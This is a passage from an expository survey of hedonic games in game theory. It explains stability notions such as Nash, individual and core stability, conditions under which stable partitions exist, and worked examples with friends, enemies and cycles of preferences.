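| 2 goes to X to avoid an enemy | 2 | none | 1, 3 |
| 1 follows 2 | 1, 2 | none | 3 |

After six moves, everyone is back where they started. Barrot and colleagues check the other possible arrangements and find that somebody can move in each of them.

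If the guests rejected their pursuers, 3 could keep 2 out of Y and the sequence would stop at the second move. Because 3 is indifferent, 2 joins Y, and 3 later leaves Y to follow 1.

Barrot and colleagues also consider people who care slightly about strangers. When two groups have the same numbers of friends and enemies, introverts prefer the one with fewer strangers and extraverts prefer the one with more. An individually stable partition always exists if everyone is an introvert, but may not exist if everyone is an extravert, even with six people. Their six-person example works much like the round table, with two people who have the same preferences sharing one of the five seats. Most of the people have a friend on one side and a stranger on the other. Extraverts accept the stranger but prefer the friend, so a slight liking for strangers is enough to create a cycle of rankings.

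### When a right to refuse departure is not enough

A cycle of rejections can rule out contractual Nash stability if nobody minds losing the people who want to leave. In Sung and Dimitrov's four-person example, 1 rejects 3, 3 rejects 2 and 2 rejects 1, as before. Now none of these three likes either of the other two, but they all like person 4, who is indifferent to everyone. A rejection counts −2 and liking person 4 counts 1.

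If two of the first three people are in the same group, one of them rejects the other and wants to leave, even if 4 is also there. Nobody objects, because nobody likes the person who is leaving. So in a stable arrangement the three must be in separate groups. If 4 is alone, any of them can join. If 4 is with 1, then 3 joins them, because 3 likes 4 and doesn't reject 1. Person 1 then leaves to get away from 3. Next, 2 joins and 3 leaves to get away from 2. Then 1 joins and 2 leaves to get away from 1, so 1 is with 4 again.

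Letting members refuse entry solves the problem. The partition {1,4}, {2}, {3} is individually stable because 1 can keep 3 out, and 2 doesn't want to join a group that includes 1.

Sung and Dimitrov also found that such examples cannot occur if everyone who likes someone is liked by at least one person, not necessarily the same one. Putting everyone who has an admirer in one big group and everyone else on their own then gives a contractually Nash stable partition. Nobody can leave the big group, because their admirer is also in it and would object. The people outside have no admirers, so by the condition they like nobody and have no reason to join a group.

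The original cycle of rejections meets this condition, so the group of three is contractually Nash stable even when everyone in it would rather be alone. In the four-person example, 1, 2 and 3 all like 4, but nobody likes 1, 2 or 3.

### Consent from both groups

Every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition. A move allowed by both the group a person leaves and the group they join makes that person better off and nobody worse off, so no partition can recur. Since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must end.

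The number of possible improvements limits the number of moves. With n people, each person ranks 2^(n−1) possible groups, so they can move up their ranking at most 2^(n−1) − 1 times. The total number of moves is therefore at most n(2^(n−1) − 1), which is 9 for three people and 5,110 for ten.

The guarantee depends on everyone's consent. Zech and Bullinger (2026), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, consider rules under which a certain share of the people who are not indifferent must agree, with a separate share for each of the two groups. If either share is below 100%, they can construct a game and starting partition from which the moves go on forever.

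Because so many people can veto a move, some contractually individually stable partitions are very unattractive. All five partitions of the one-way circle of three qualify under both rules, including those that pair somebody with an enemy. The starting partition therefore matters. If everyone starts alone, nobody can end up worse off than alone, because no move makes anyone worse off. As Zech and Bullinger note, the resulting partition is both individually rational and contractually individually stable.

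They also show that in an additively separable game, any partition that people can reach in this way can be reached in few moves. Each group in the final partition has exactly one member who never moved. Everyone else can go straight from being alone to their final group, in the order of their last moves in the original sequence. Twelve people who end up in four groups therefore need only eight moves.

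These shortened moves are still possible. Nobody can veto a departure, because each person is alone before moving. The receiving group contains only people who were there in the original sequence and did not object. Some other members may be missing because they later left for good, but the newcomer did not veto their departure and therefore didn't like them. The group is at least as attractive to the newcomer without them.

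This shortcut requires knowing the final partition. Zech and Bullinger show that if people make whatever moves are possible, the number of moves can be exponential in the size of the game, even when everyone starts alone.

The long sequences of moves depend on people who like someone who is indifferent to them. Suppose x joins a group because x likes y. If y rejected x, y would have refused, and if y likes x, y will not let x leave. So x can both join and leave only if y is indifferent. If no one has such a one-sided attachment, everyone who starts alone moves at most once. If s of the n people have one, Zech and Bullinger can find a sequence of at most s^s + n moves, which is 47 when n is 20 and s is 3. No one yet knows whether there is a fast method for all additively separable games.

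A fast method exists if the partition need not be individually rational. Haris Aziz, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig published one in 2013, but Bullinger and colleagues found that it can return a partition that isn't stable, and corrected it. In the corrected version, people take turns to choose. Each chooser can start a group with their favourites among those still free, or join an existing group and bring some favourites along. Earlier choosers in that group can keep out anyone they reject. Each chooser gets the best group available at the time, and the people they bring along cannot leave because the chooser objects. However, those people have no say and may be with someone they reject.

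### Limits on group size

This corrected method still works if groups have a maximum size but no minimum. Bullinger and colleagues also found that contractually Nash stable partitions always exist when groups can have at most two members. People can again choose in turn, each taking their favourite among those not yet in a pair, or nobody. A chooser has no better option later and will not let their partner leave. When groups can have up to three members, such a partition may not exist, as the example with the popular fourth person shows.

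A minimum group size causes more problems. Suppose nobody may leave a group if that would make it too small. If any two people give each other the same number, a Nash stable partition still exists, provided that the limits permit any partition at all. As before, the permitted partition with the highest total is Nash stable. A contractually individually stable partition also exists, even if the numbers are not mutual.

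Individual stability can fail even if nobody rejects anybody. Suppose five people stand in a circle, each likes only the next person and is indifferent to the rest, and groups must have two or three members. The five must then split into a group of three and a pair. Somebody in the group of three always likes a member of the pair and wants to join, and the pair has room and no reason to refuse. From {1,2,3}, {4,5}, person 3 joins 4, which makes {1,2}, {3,4,5}. Then 5 joins 1, 2 joins 3, and so on. Without the size limits, all five could be together, which is Nash stable.

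Contractual Nash stability can fail with the same size limits. In this example, nobody likes anyone. Two of the five people reject each other, and the other three form a cycle of rejections. The group of three always contains either the two who reject each other or at least two people from the cycle, so someone in it rejects another member. That person can move to the group of two, which contains nobody they reject, and nobody minds their leaving.

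Bullinger and colleagues show that even contractual individual stability can fail if people may leave a group that then becomes too small. Suppose there are four people and groups must again have two or three members, so the only permitted partitions consist of two pairs. Person 1 and each of the others like each other, and the others are indifferent among themselves. In {1,2}, {3,4}, person 3 wants to join 1, who welcomes this, and neither 2 nor 4 objects. The move leaves 4 in a group below the minimum size, but it is allowed, so the partition is unstable. The other two ways of forming pairs are unstable for the same reason.

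## The core and cycles of preferred groups

When people can move only one at a time, they can get stuck in groups that two of them would rather leave together. Suppose person 1 is with 3, and person 2 is with 4. Persons 1 and 2 value each other at 3. Persons 1 and 3 value each other at 1, as do 2 and 4. Persons 1 and 4 value each other at −5, as do 2 and 3, and persons 3 and 4 are indifferent to each other. If 1 joins 2, person 4 is there too, so the group is worth only 3 − 5 = −2 to person 1. Person 2 would likewise get −2 by joining 1, because 3 is there. The partition is Nash stable, but 1 and 2 could leave together and form a pair, which is worth 3 to each of them instead of 1.

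### Blocking groups

A blocking group is a set of people who would all be strictly better off as a group of their own. They can come from one group or from several, and they need nobody's permission to leave. A partition is core stable if it has no blocking group. The core is the set of all core stable partitions, so it is empty when no partition is core stable. A single person who would rather be alone counts as a blocking group, so every core stable partition is individually rational.

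Strict core stability is more demanding than core stability. A group weakly blocks a partition if forming it would make at least one member better off and no member worse off. A partition is strictly core stable if no group weakly blocks it. Suppose 1 likes 2, and 2 is indifferent to 1. If they are apart, the partition is core stable, because 2 gains nothing from forming a pair. It is not strictly core stable, because the pair would help 1 without hurting 2. It isn't individually stable either, since 1 can join 2 without 2 objecting.

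*Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Aziz and Brandl, 2012) shows that a strictly core stable partition is always both core stable and individually stable. Neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. The four people above have a Nash stable partition that is not core stable. When the pursuer and the pursued are apart, the partition is core stable because the pursued would rather be alone, so no group blocks it, but it is not Nash stable because the pursuer wants to move.

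A game can have a core stable partition without having a strictly core stable one. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2015) gives an example with three people who care only about the size of their group. They like pairs best and are indifferent between being alone and being all together. The partition {1,2}, {3} is core stable because persons 1 and 2 can't do any better. But it is not strictly core stable, because 2 could pair up with 3 instead, which would help 3 and make no difference to 2. The same argument applies to the other two partitions with a pair, and any pair blocks the partitions where everyone is alone or all together.

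### Three people with an empty core

In the three-person cycle of rankings, which comes from Woeginger, everyone accepts either of the others as a partner and likes the group of three least. Person 1 prefers 2 to 3, person 2 prefers 3 to 1, and person 3 prefers 1 to 2. Each of the five partitions has a blocking group:

| Partition | Blocking group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | {2,3} | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 2 to being alone |
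| {2,3}, {1} | {1,3} | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 prefers 3 to being alone |
| {1,3}, {2} | {1,2} | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 prefers 1 to being alone |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | any pair | everyone prefers either partner to being alone |
| {1,2,3} | any pair or any one person | everyone likes this group least |

The moves that rule out individual stability in this game form the same blocking groups. When two people are together, one of them can form the blocking pair by joining the person who is alone.

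No one in this game rejects anyone else as a partner. People reject only the group of three, and their rankings of the pairs form the cycle. The cycle of rejections, by contrast, has a core stable partition under both standard rules. With enemy-oriented preferences, it is stable for everyone to be alone, because every pair contains someone who rejects the other. With friend-oriented preferences, it is stable for all three to be together, because any pair that left would include someone who lost their only friend.

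Stability also depends on where people rank the group of three. Suppose everyone prefers it to being alone but likes both of their possible pairs better. The core is still empty, because any pair blocks the group of three. Now suppose everyone ranks the group of three between their favourite pair and their other pair. Person 1 would still like to leave with 2, but 2 would rather stay in the group of three than pair with 1. The same is true of the other pairs, so the group of three is core stable, although the rankings of the pairs still form a cycle.

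With four people, a cycle of rankings need not empty the core even if people accept only pairs. In an example from Aziz and Brandl, four people are in a circle and each accepts only their two neighbours. Person 1 prefers 2 to 4, person 2 prefers 3 to 1, person 3 prefers 4 to 2, and person 4 prefers 1 to 3. The partition {1,2}, {3,4} is core stable. Person 2 would rather be with 3, and 4 would rather be with 1, but 3 and 1 already have their favourites. The partition {1,4}, {2,3} is core stable for similar reasons. (Whether a cycle is odd or even turns out to be decisive in the roommates problem.)

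These two partitions are core stable only because a blocking group needs the agreement of all its members. In {1,2}, {3,4}, persons 2 and 4 would both be with their favourites if they could swap places without the consent of 1 and 3. The swap produces {1,4}, {2,3}, where 1 and 3 could gain by swapping places, which restores the first partition. Aziz and Brandl use this example to show that a partition can be Nash stable and strictly core stable but not strong Nash stable. Strong Nash stability requires that no set of people can all gain by rearranging themselves among the groups without the others' consent.

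### Removing the best group

The core can't be empty if there is always a group that all its members like best. Sönmez and colleagues call this the top coalition property. It requires that, whichever set of people we look at, some group within that set is at least as good for each of its members as any other group they could form within the set. One can then find a core stable partition as follows:

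1. Start with all the people.
2. Find a group that all its members rank first among the groups that the remaining people can form.
3. Make it one of the groups of the partition, and remove its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody remains.

Suppose four people accept only pairs. Persons 1 and 2 like each other best. Person 3 likes 1 best and then 4, and person 4 likes 2 best and then 3. The procedure first makes {1,2} a group and removes it. Persons 3 and 4 both rank {3,4} first among the groups they can still form, so that is the other group. Person 3 would rather be with 1, and person 4 with 2, but 1 and 2 prefer each other.

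The same reasoning works in general. Nobody in the group removed first can do better, so none of them will join a blocking group. Members of the next group could do better only with someone from the first group, who would refuse. Likewise, members of each later group could do better only with someone removed earlier, who would also refuse.

In the three-person cycle of rankings, the procedure stops before removing anyone. Person 1 ranks {1,2} first, person 2 ranks {2,3} first, and person 3 ranks {1,3} first, so no group is the first choice of all its members. If any one of the three left, the other two would be each other's best option and the procedure would work.

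The top coalition property is sufficient for a core stable partition to exist, but not necessary. The circle of four has two core stable partitions even though it lacks the property, because everyone's favourite neighbour prefers someone else.

Sönmez and colleagues also give a weaker version of the property that is still sufficient. Not all members of the chosen group have to like it best, as long as we can order them so that each could do better only with the help of someone earlier. For example, person 1 may like {1,2,3} best, while 2 would rather be with only 1, and 3 with only 2. Since 1 won't leave, 2 can't do better, and 2 won't leave with 3.

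Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer published an older condition, the common ranking property, in 1988. It requires a single ranking of all the groups that agrees with each person's own ranking of the groups they could belong to. The highest-ranked group among the remaining people is then always best for all its members, so the procedure never stops early. Common ranking is therefore also sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because it implies the top coalition property, which isn't necessary either.

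The three people in the cycle of rankings can't have a common ranking, because it would have to put {1,2} above {1,3} to agree with person 1, {1,3} above {2,3} to agree with person 3, and {2,3} above {1,2} to agree with person 2.

Suksompong mentions student projects in which the amount of work depends on group size and students care only about how much they have to do, so they have a common ranking of groups. If several groups tie for first place, Suksompong picks one of the largest, which makes the resulting partition individually stable as well as core stable.

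A two-person example shows why the size of the removed group matters. Suppose person 1 doesn't mind whether person 2 is there, but 2 wants to be with 1, and the common ranking has {1} and {1,2} tied at the top. If the procedure removes {1}, person 2 ends up alone and could join 1 without 1 objecting. If it removes {1,2}, nobody wants to move.

### Balanced families of groups

Bogomolnaia and Jackson use a different condition, called ordinal balancedness. Suppose people could divide their time between several groups, and all members of a group had to spend the same share of their time in it. A family of groups is balanced if we can choose these shares so that everyone's time adds up to 1. For example, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} form a balanced family, because each pair can meet half the time. Any partition is also balanced, with a share of 1 for each group.

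A game is ordinally balanced if, for every balanced family of groups, some partition puts each person in a group they like at least as much as their worst group in the family. In other words, if people could divide their time among the groups in a family, they could also each settle in a single group that is no worse for them than the worst one they would have spent time in.

The three-person cycle of rankings fails this test. In the family of three pairs, everyone's worst group is their second-choice pair, so a suitable partition would have to put each of the three people in a pair, which is impossible. The circle of four passes the test. For instance, if its four pairs of neighbours each meet half the time, the partition {1,2}, {3,4} puts everyone in one of the groups they already spend time in.

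Ordinal balancedness is sufficient but not necessary for a core stable partition to exist. Suppose person 2 in the three-person game instead prefers 1 to 3. Then 1 and 2 like each other best, and {1,2}, {3} is core stable. The game is still not ordinally balanced, because the three pairs form a balanced family and every partition leaves somebody without a pair. It does have the top coalition property, whereas the circle of four is ordinally balanced but lacks that property, so neither condition implies the other.

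Iehlé (2007), in *The core-partition of a hedonic game*, found a condition that is both sufficient and necessary, called pivotal balancedness. One first chooses some key members from every possible group. A family of groups now counts as balanced if the sets of key members are balanced. As before, for each such family, there must be a partition in which everyone's group is at least as good as the worst of their groups in the family. The game is pivotally balanced if this holds for at least one choice of key members.

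Every game with a core stable partition is pivotally balanced, and this is easy to show. No group blocks the partition, so every possible group has at least one member who would not gain by forming it. We choose all such members as the group's key members. In a balanced family, everyone is a key member of at least one group, and their group in the core stable partition is at least as good for them as that one. The core stable partition therefore passes the test for every balanced family. The converse, that every pivotally balanced game has a core stable partition, is harder to prove.

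In the changed three-person game, the core stable partition is {1,2}, {3}. Persons 1 and 2 would not leave each other for 3, so 1 is the key member of {1,3} and 2 is the key member of {2,3}. Person 3 is not a key member of any pair. The three pairs therefore no longer count as a balanced family, which removes the obstacle. For the original cycle of rankings, no choice of key members removes it.

The condition is exact, but it doesn't give an easy way to find out whether the core is empty. Cesco (2013) points out in *Subordinated Hedonic Games* that we have to pick the key members before we can check for balance. In the argument above, we picked them by looking at a core stable partition, which is what we were trying to find.

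Cesco shows that the problem becomes smaller if the chosen members of each group like forming their own group at least as much as being in the whole group. One can then consider only the groups of chosen members. If a larger group blocks a partition, its chosen members also block it, so a partition that is core stable in the smaller problem is core stable in the original game. The condition holds, for example, for pessimists, who judge a group by the member they like least. The chosen members of a larger group can then be one person and that person's favourite in the group, so it is enough to look at pairs and single people.

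### When shared members agree

In 2012 Marek Pycia proposed a condition on pairs of people instead of groups. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two people agree on which of two groups is better whenever both groups include them both. This is weaker than a common ranking, because two people need to agree only about groups they would share. It can arise when group members share what they earn, if the sharing rule always gives any two people their larger shares in the same group.

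For a single game, alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for a nonempty core. In the three-person cycle of rankings, the groups containing both 1 and 2 are {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and both people prefer the pair. The same is true of the other two pairs of people, so the preferences are aligned, but the core is empty. In the version where everyone ranks the group of three second, 1 prefers {1,2} to {1,2,3} and 2 does not. Those preferences are not aligned, but the group of three is core stable.

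Pycia's theorem is about a range of possible preferences. If enough different groups and rankings are possible, all the games in the range have a core stable partition if and only if preferences are aligned in all of them.

The three-person game shows how this rules out cycles. Suppose the range also includes a game with the same rankings of pairs, but in which person 1 likes the group of three less than {1,2} and more than {1,3}. If preferences are aligned, 2 must also prefer {1,2} to the group of three. Since 2 likes {2,3} even more, 2 prefers {2,3} to the group of three, and 3 must agree. Since 3 likes {1,3} even more, 3 prefers {1,3} to the group of three, and 1 must agree, which contradicts 1's ranking. So the cycle cannot occur if all the preferences in the range are aligned and the range allows person 1 to rank the group of three between {1,2} and {1,3}.

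| Condition | Sufficient for a core stable partition? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Common ranking | yes | no |
| Top coalition property | yes | no |
| Ordinal balancedness | yes | no |
| Pairwise alignment in one game | no | no |
| Pairwise alignment in all games of a rich enough range | yes, for every game in the range | yes, if every game in the range is to have one |
| Pivotal balancedness | yes | yes |

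### How many people can move together

If any two people in an additively separable game give each other the same number, there is always a Nash stable partition, in which nobody would gain by moving alone. Sönmez and colleagues found that the core can still be empty, so a stable partition may not exist when any number of people can move together. In *Can Selfish Groups be Self-Enforcing?*, Ducoffe, Mazauric and Chaintreau (2012) worked out how many people can move together before a stable partition is no longer guaranteed.

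The motivating example is a social network whose users share information with everyone in their group and may want to keep it from an employer or a former partner. Each pair of people has a mutual value, which is minus infinity if they are in conflict, so the other members of a group can't make up for the presence of someone you are in conflict with. Up to k people can leave their groups together and join the same existing group, or start a new one, if each of them is strictly better off. They don't need the consent of the people they join. A partition is k-stable if no such move is possible. If k is the total number of people, a k-stable partition is also core stable, because the members of any blocking group could leave and start a new group.

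The simplest case has only two values, minus infinity and 1. People then want to be in the largest group that contains nobody they are in conflict with. Jon Kleinberg and Katrina Ligett had already shown that k-stable partitions exist for every k in this case. Ducoffe and colleagues give a short proof that lists the group sizes from largest to smallest. Everyone who moves ends up in a larger group, so the new group is larger than any group that lost a member, and any group larger than the new one stays the same. Each move therefore leads to a list that comes later in dictionary order, so the moves must end.

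For example, suppose twelve people form four groups of three friends. One person in each group, the connector, is also friends with the other three connectors, and all other pairs are in conflict. Nobody can gain from a move by three or fewer people, but the four connectors can form a group of their own. Each of them then has three friends instead of two, and the group sizes change from 3, 3, 3, 3 to 4, 2, 2, 2, 2.

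The total value of everyone's group falls from 24 to 20 in this move, although all four movers gain. With one mover, the total always rises by twice the mover's gain, which is why a Nash stable partition exists. When friends move together, each of them counts the other's company as a gain, so the sum of their gains counts their friendship twice. The correct formula is:

change in the total = 2 × (sum of the movers' gains − value of the new pairings among the movers)

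The new pairings are those between movers who were in different groups before. The four connectors gain 1 each and have six new pairings worth 1 each, so the total changes by 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. The list of sizes still guarantees that the moves end, but they can take much longer. Ten people who start out alone can make at most 20 moves if they move one at a time, and Ducoffe and colleagues show that letting two people move together doesn't increase this maximum. If four can move together, the maximum grows faster than any fixed power of the number of people.

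### Why neutrals and favourites lower the limit

If some people are indifferent to each other, a larger group need not contain more friends, so comparing lists of sizes no longer works, but the formula for the total is still useful. If the possible values are minus infinity, 0 and 1, every mover gains at least 1. Two movers together gain at least 2, and at most one new friendship is between the two of them, so the total rises. A 2-stable partition therefore always exists.

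Three movers gain at least 3, but if they are all friends with each other, they may have three new friendships, and the total may not change. If no three people are all friends with each other, three movers have at most two new friendships, so the total rises again. More generally, Ducoffe and colleagues show that a k-stable partition exists if the friendships contain no cycle of k or fewer people.

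Without this restriction, even a 3-stable partition may not exist. One counterexample has eighteen people. We can picture twelve as the residents of four houses, with three friends in each. The others are four lodgers and two visitors, P and Q. Lodger 1 is friends with everyone in house 1 and with two residents of house 2, and is indifferent to the third. The other lodgers have the same relations with the house with their number and the next one, and house 1 comes after house 4. Lodgers with consecutive numbers are friends, as are lodgers 4 and 1. P is friends with the residents of houses 1 and 3, and Q with those of houses 2 and 4. Both are friends with all the lodgers. All other pairs are in conflict.

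Suppose lodgers 1 and 4 and visitor P are in house 1, lodger 2 and visitor Q are in house 2, and lodger 3 is in house 3. House 4 has only its residents. Lodgers 3 and 4 and visitor Q can now move there together:

| Mover | Friends before | Friends in house 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lodger 3 | 3 residents | 2 residents, lodger 4 and Q |
| Lodger 4 | 2 residents, lodger 1 and P | 3 residents, lodger 3 and Q |
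| Q | 3 residents and lodger 2 | 3 residents, lodgers 3 and 4 |

Each of them gains one friend, but only if all three move. House 3 now has only its residents, and everyone else is arranged as before but one house further back. Lodgers 2 and 3 and visitor P can therefore move to house 3 together, and so on. After four such moves, everyone is back where they started. The total never changes, because each move has three gains of 1 and three new friendships. If lodger 4 liked all three residents of house 1 instead of two, lodger 4 would already have five friends there and would not join the first move.

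If people can like some friends more than others, two movers are enough to rule out stability. Another example from Ducoffe and colleagues has six people. X, Y and Z are all in conflict with each other. A is in conflict with X, B with Y, and C with Z. A, B and C value each other at 2, and the remaining values are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | conflict | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | conflict | 4 |
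| C | 4 | 3 | conflict |

Suppose B and C are with X, A is with Y, and Z is alone. The group is worth 4 to A and 3 + 2 = 5 to B. If A and B move to Z together, A gets 3 + 2 = 5 and B gets 4 + 2 = 6. The moves then continue as follows:

| Move | With X | With Y | With Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | B, C | A | none |
| A and B go to Z | C | none | A, B |
| A and C go to Y | none | A, C | B |
| B and C go to X | B, C | A | none |

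In every move, each mover gains 1 and the two have a new pairing worth 2, so the total stays the same. The person they join also gains, so the three form a blocking group. Every other partition also has a blocking group, so the core is empty. But the starting partition is Nash stable, because nobody can gain by moving alone.

The three groups of three contain the three-person cycle of rankings. A prefers the group with C to the group with B, B prefers the group with A to the group with C, and C prefers the group with B to the group with A. As Suksompong notes, mutual values can't produce such a cycle among pairs. A and C would have to value each other more than A and B do, A and B more than B and C do, and B and C more than A and C do. Mutual values can produce the cycle when the groups also include X, Y and Z.

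These are the limits that Ducoffe and colleagues found for mutual values:

| Possible values | Most people who can move together if a stable partition must always exist |
|---|---|
| Minus infinity and one positive number | any number |
| No negative values, or no positive values | any number |
| Finite negative values, zero, and one positive number large enough to outweigh all the negative ones | any number |
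| Minus infinity, 0 and 1, with or without other negative whole numbers | two |
| Minus infinity and two different positive numbers | one |

Stability can fail even without conflicts valued at minus infinity. For any positive whole numbers a and b, Ducoffe and colleagues can construct a game in which every pair of people value each other at either b or −a, and no partition is stable when up to 2(a + b + 1) people can move together. With values of 1 and −1, this limit is six people.

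## Friends, enemies and yes-or-no preferences

In every game with an empty core in the last section, some people prefer one acceptable group to another. If people instead only accept or reject whole groups, or sort each other into friends and enemies and count them, the core is never empty. There may still be no strictly core stable partition. The core can be empty, however, if people can also be neutral toward each other.

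### Accepting or rejecting whole groups

In the yes-or-no games of Aziz and colleagues, each person finds every group either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They proved that these games always have a core stable partition, which one can find as follows:

1. Find a largest group that satisfies all its members.
2. Make it one of the groups of the partition, and remove its members.
3. Repeat until no group of the remaining people satisfies all its members.
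4. Put each remaining person in a group of their own.

Everyone in a blocking group must be strictly better off. With only two levels of preference, they must all be unsatisfied now and satisfied in the new group. The people removed in step 2 are already satisfied, so they won't join. A blocking group would therefore have to consist only of people from step 4, but the procedure would not have stopped if such a group existed.

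This argument doesn't depend on group size, so any group that satisfies all its members works in step 1, but the choice can affect how many people end up satisfied. In the four-person example from the first section, if we first remove {1,2,3}, person 4 is alone and satisfied. But {1,2,4} is just as large and also satisfies all its members, since 4 objects only to being with 2 and 3 at once. If we remove that group first, person 3, who wants to be with 1 or 2, ends up alone and unsatisfied. The partition {1,2,4}, {3} is still core stable, because 1 and 2 have nothing to gain by leaving 4 for 3.

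An empty core therefore requires someone with at least three levels of preference, and one such person is not enough. If only person 1 has more than two levels, we can start with the group that 1 likes best among those that satisfy all their other members, then continue as before. A blocking group that included 1 would also have to satisfy all its other members, so 1 can't like it better than the first group.

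If everyone sorts groups into three levels, the core can be empty. Suppose everyone in the three-person cycle of rankings is indifferent between being alone and being in the group of three. Person 1 then ranks {1,2} first, {1,3} second, and {1} and {1,2,3} tied for last. Any pair still blocks the partitions where everyone is alone or all together, and each partition with a pair is blocked by another pair.

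### Enemies first

People who count friends and enemies can have many levels of preference. Even so, Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues proved in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* that a core stable partition always exists under both enemy-oriented and friend-oriented preferences if there are no neutrals.

With enemy-oriented preferences, we form a group from a largest set of people who all accept each other, remove its members, and repeat with the people who remain. Nobody has an enemy in their group. Each member of such a group of s people has s − 1 friends, so everyone prefers larger groups of this kind to smaller ones.

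A blocking group can't contain anyone who rejects another member, because that person would be worse off with an enemy in the group. That leaves only groups whose members all accept each other, and their size gives a common ranking. As we saw in the last section, repeatedly removing the highest-ranked group then produces a core stable partition.

For example, suppose 1, 2 and 3 all accept each other, as do 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. All other pairs reject each other. The procedure first removes {1,2,3}. It then removes either {4,5}, which leaves 6 alone, or {5,6}, which leaves 4 alone. Both partitions are core stable. In the second partition, 4 would like to be with 3, but 3 already has two friends and would have only one in a group with just 4.

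Every core stable partition can come from this procedure. If we list its groups from largest to smallest, each must be a largest set of people who all accept each other among those not yet listed. Otherwise a larger such set would block the partition, because all its members would be in smaller groups. Durand, Erlacher and colleagues (2025) use this in *Parameterized Complexity of Hedonic Games with Enemy-Oriented Preferences* to check whether a given partition is core stable. Because the first group listed is a largest such set in the whole game, finding a core stable partition is at least as hard as finding the largest set of people who all accept each other, which can take a very long time in large games.

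The theorem depends on all friends counting the same. Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen (2023), in *Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences*, also consider a broader kind of enemy-oriented preferences, in which people can like some friends more than others but adding an enemy still makes a group worse, no matter how many friends come too. The round table of five fits this description, because a person's two neighbours are worth only 2 + 1 = 3 together, too little to offset an enemy at −4. We saw that its core is empty.

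### Friends first

With friend-oriented preferences, two people belong in the same group if each can reach the other through a chain in which each person accepts the next.

Suppose 1 and 2 accept each other, 3 and 4 accept each other, and 2 also accepts 3. Nobody accepts anyone else. Person 2 can reach 3 and 4 through a chain of acceptances, but neither can reach 2, so the groups are {1,2} and {3,4}. Person 2 would like to have 3 as well, but 3 and 4 would only gain enemies if the groups merged.

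The resulting partition is core stable, and even strictly core stable. To prove this, we order its groups so that friendships between groups only lead from earlier groups to later ones. This is possible because if friendships led from one group to another and back, all these people could reach each other and would be in the same group.

Now suppose some people leave to form a new group. Let C be the last of the old groups that any of them come from. The people from C have no friends in the earlier groups, so their only friends in the new group are also from C. There are two possibilities:

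- Some members of C stay behind. Since chains of friendship connect all of C, someone who leaves has a friend who stays. That person loses a friend and gains none.
- All members of C leave, and people from other groups join them. Everyone from C keeps the same friends but has more enemies.

In both cases someone is worse off, so the new group doesn't even weakly block the partition.

Unlike the enemy-oriented theorem, this one still holds if people like some friends more than others. Klaus and colleagues require only that adding a friend makes a group better, no matter how many enemies come too. For example, if the five people at the round table have such preferences, the group of all five is strictly core stable, because everyone can reach everyone else through their neighbours.

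For the one-way circle of three, the two procedures find the core stable partitions described earlier. With enemy-oriented preferences everyone is alone, because no two people accept each other. With friend-oriented preferences all three are together, because everyone can reach everyone else. Both partitions are strictly core stable, and each is the only core stable partition under its rule. In almost every other partition, someone would rather be alone. The one exception is when friend-oriented people are all alone, since they would all rather be together. The same is true of longer one-way circles in which everyone accepts only the next person.

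Other friend-oriented games have more than one core stable partition. Suppose 1 accepts only 2, 2 accepts both of the others, and 3 accepts only 1. Friendships lead from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, so the procedure puts all three together. But {1,2}, {3} is also strictly core stable, because 1 would be worse off in any other group and 3 would rather be alone than with only 2.

A core stable partition can split the groups that the procedure finds, as in this example, but Klaus and colleagues show that it can't combine people from different groups. Suppose some people in a group can't reach person x through friends in the group. None of them counts x, or anyone who can reach x, as a friend, since otherwise they could reach x too. If they left together, they would lose only enemies, so they would be better off.

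Klaus and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the partition that the procedure finds. If an organiser asks people whom they accept and always uses this partition, nobody can gain by giving a false answer. They prove that no other method that always chooses a core stable partition has this property. Suppose the organiser would instead choose {1,2}, {3} in the last example. Person 2 could pretend to accept only 3. The answers would then match the one-way circle of three, whose only core stable partition is the group of three, so 2 would get both friends instead of one.

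### Two rivals for one partner

There is no such guarantee of strict core stability under enemy-oriented preferences. Suppose 1 and 2 accept each other, 2 and 3 accept each other, and 1 and 3 reject each other. This example also comes from *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*. Persons 1 and 3 are rivals for 2, who would like to have both. Every partition has a weakly blocking group:

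| Partition | Weakly blocking group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | {2,3} | 3 gains a friend, and 2 has one friend either way |
| {2,3}, {1} | {1,2} | 1 gains a friend, and 2 has one friend either way |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2} or {2,3} | both members gain a friend |
| {1,3}, {2} | {1} or {3} | each is with an enemy |
| {1,2,3} | {1} or {3} | each is with an enemy |

The first two partitions are core stable because 2 doesn't gain by changing partners. But they aren't strictly core stable, because the player left alone would gain by pairing with 2, and 2 would be no worse off. This failure doesn't require a cycle of rejections or rankings. If 2 liked 1 even slightly more than 3, the partition {1,2}, {3} would be strictly core stable.

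The partition {1,2}, {3} is also Nash stable. Person 3 doesn't want to join a group with person 1, and person 2 has no reason to move. So the lack of a strictly core stable partition matters only if indifferent people go along with others who would gain.

With friend-oriented preferences, the group of three is strictly core stable. Person 2 has both friends there, and persons 1 and 3 would rather put up with each other than lose person 2.

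The same rivalry can occur in a yes-or-no game. Suppose person 1 wants to be with person 2 but not person 3, person 3 wants to be with 2 but not 1, and 2 wants to be with at least one of them. Again no partition is strictly core stable. Aziz and colleagues give nearly the same example, but in their version 1 and 3 don't object to each other, so the group of three satisfies everyone and the example fails.

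### The circle of five

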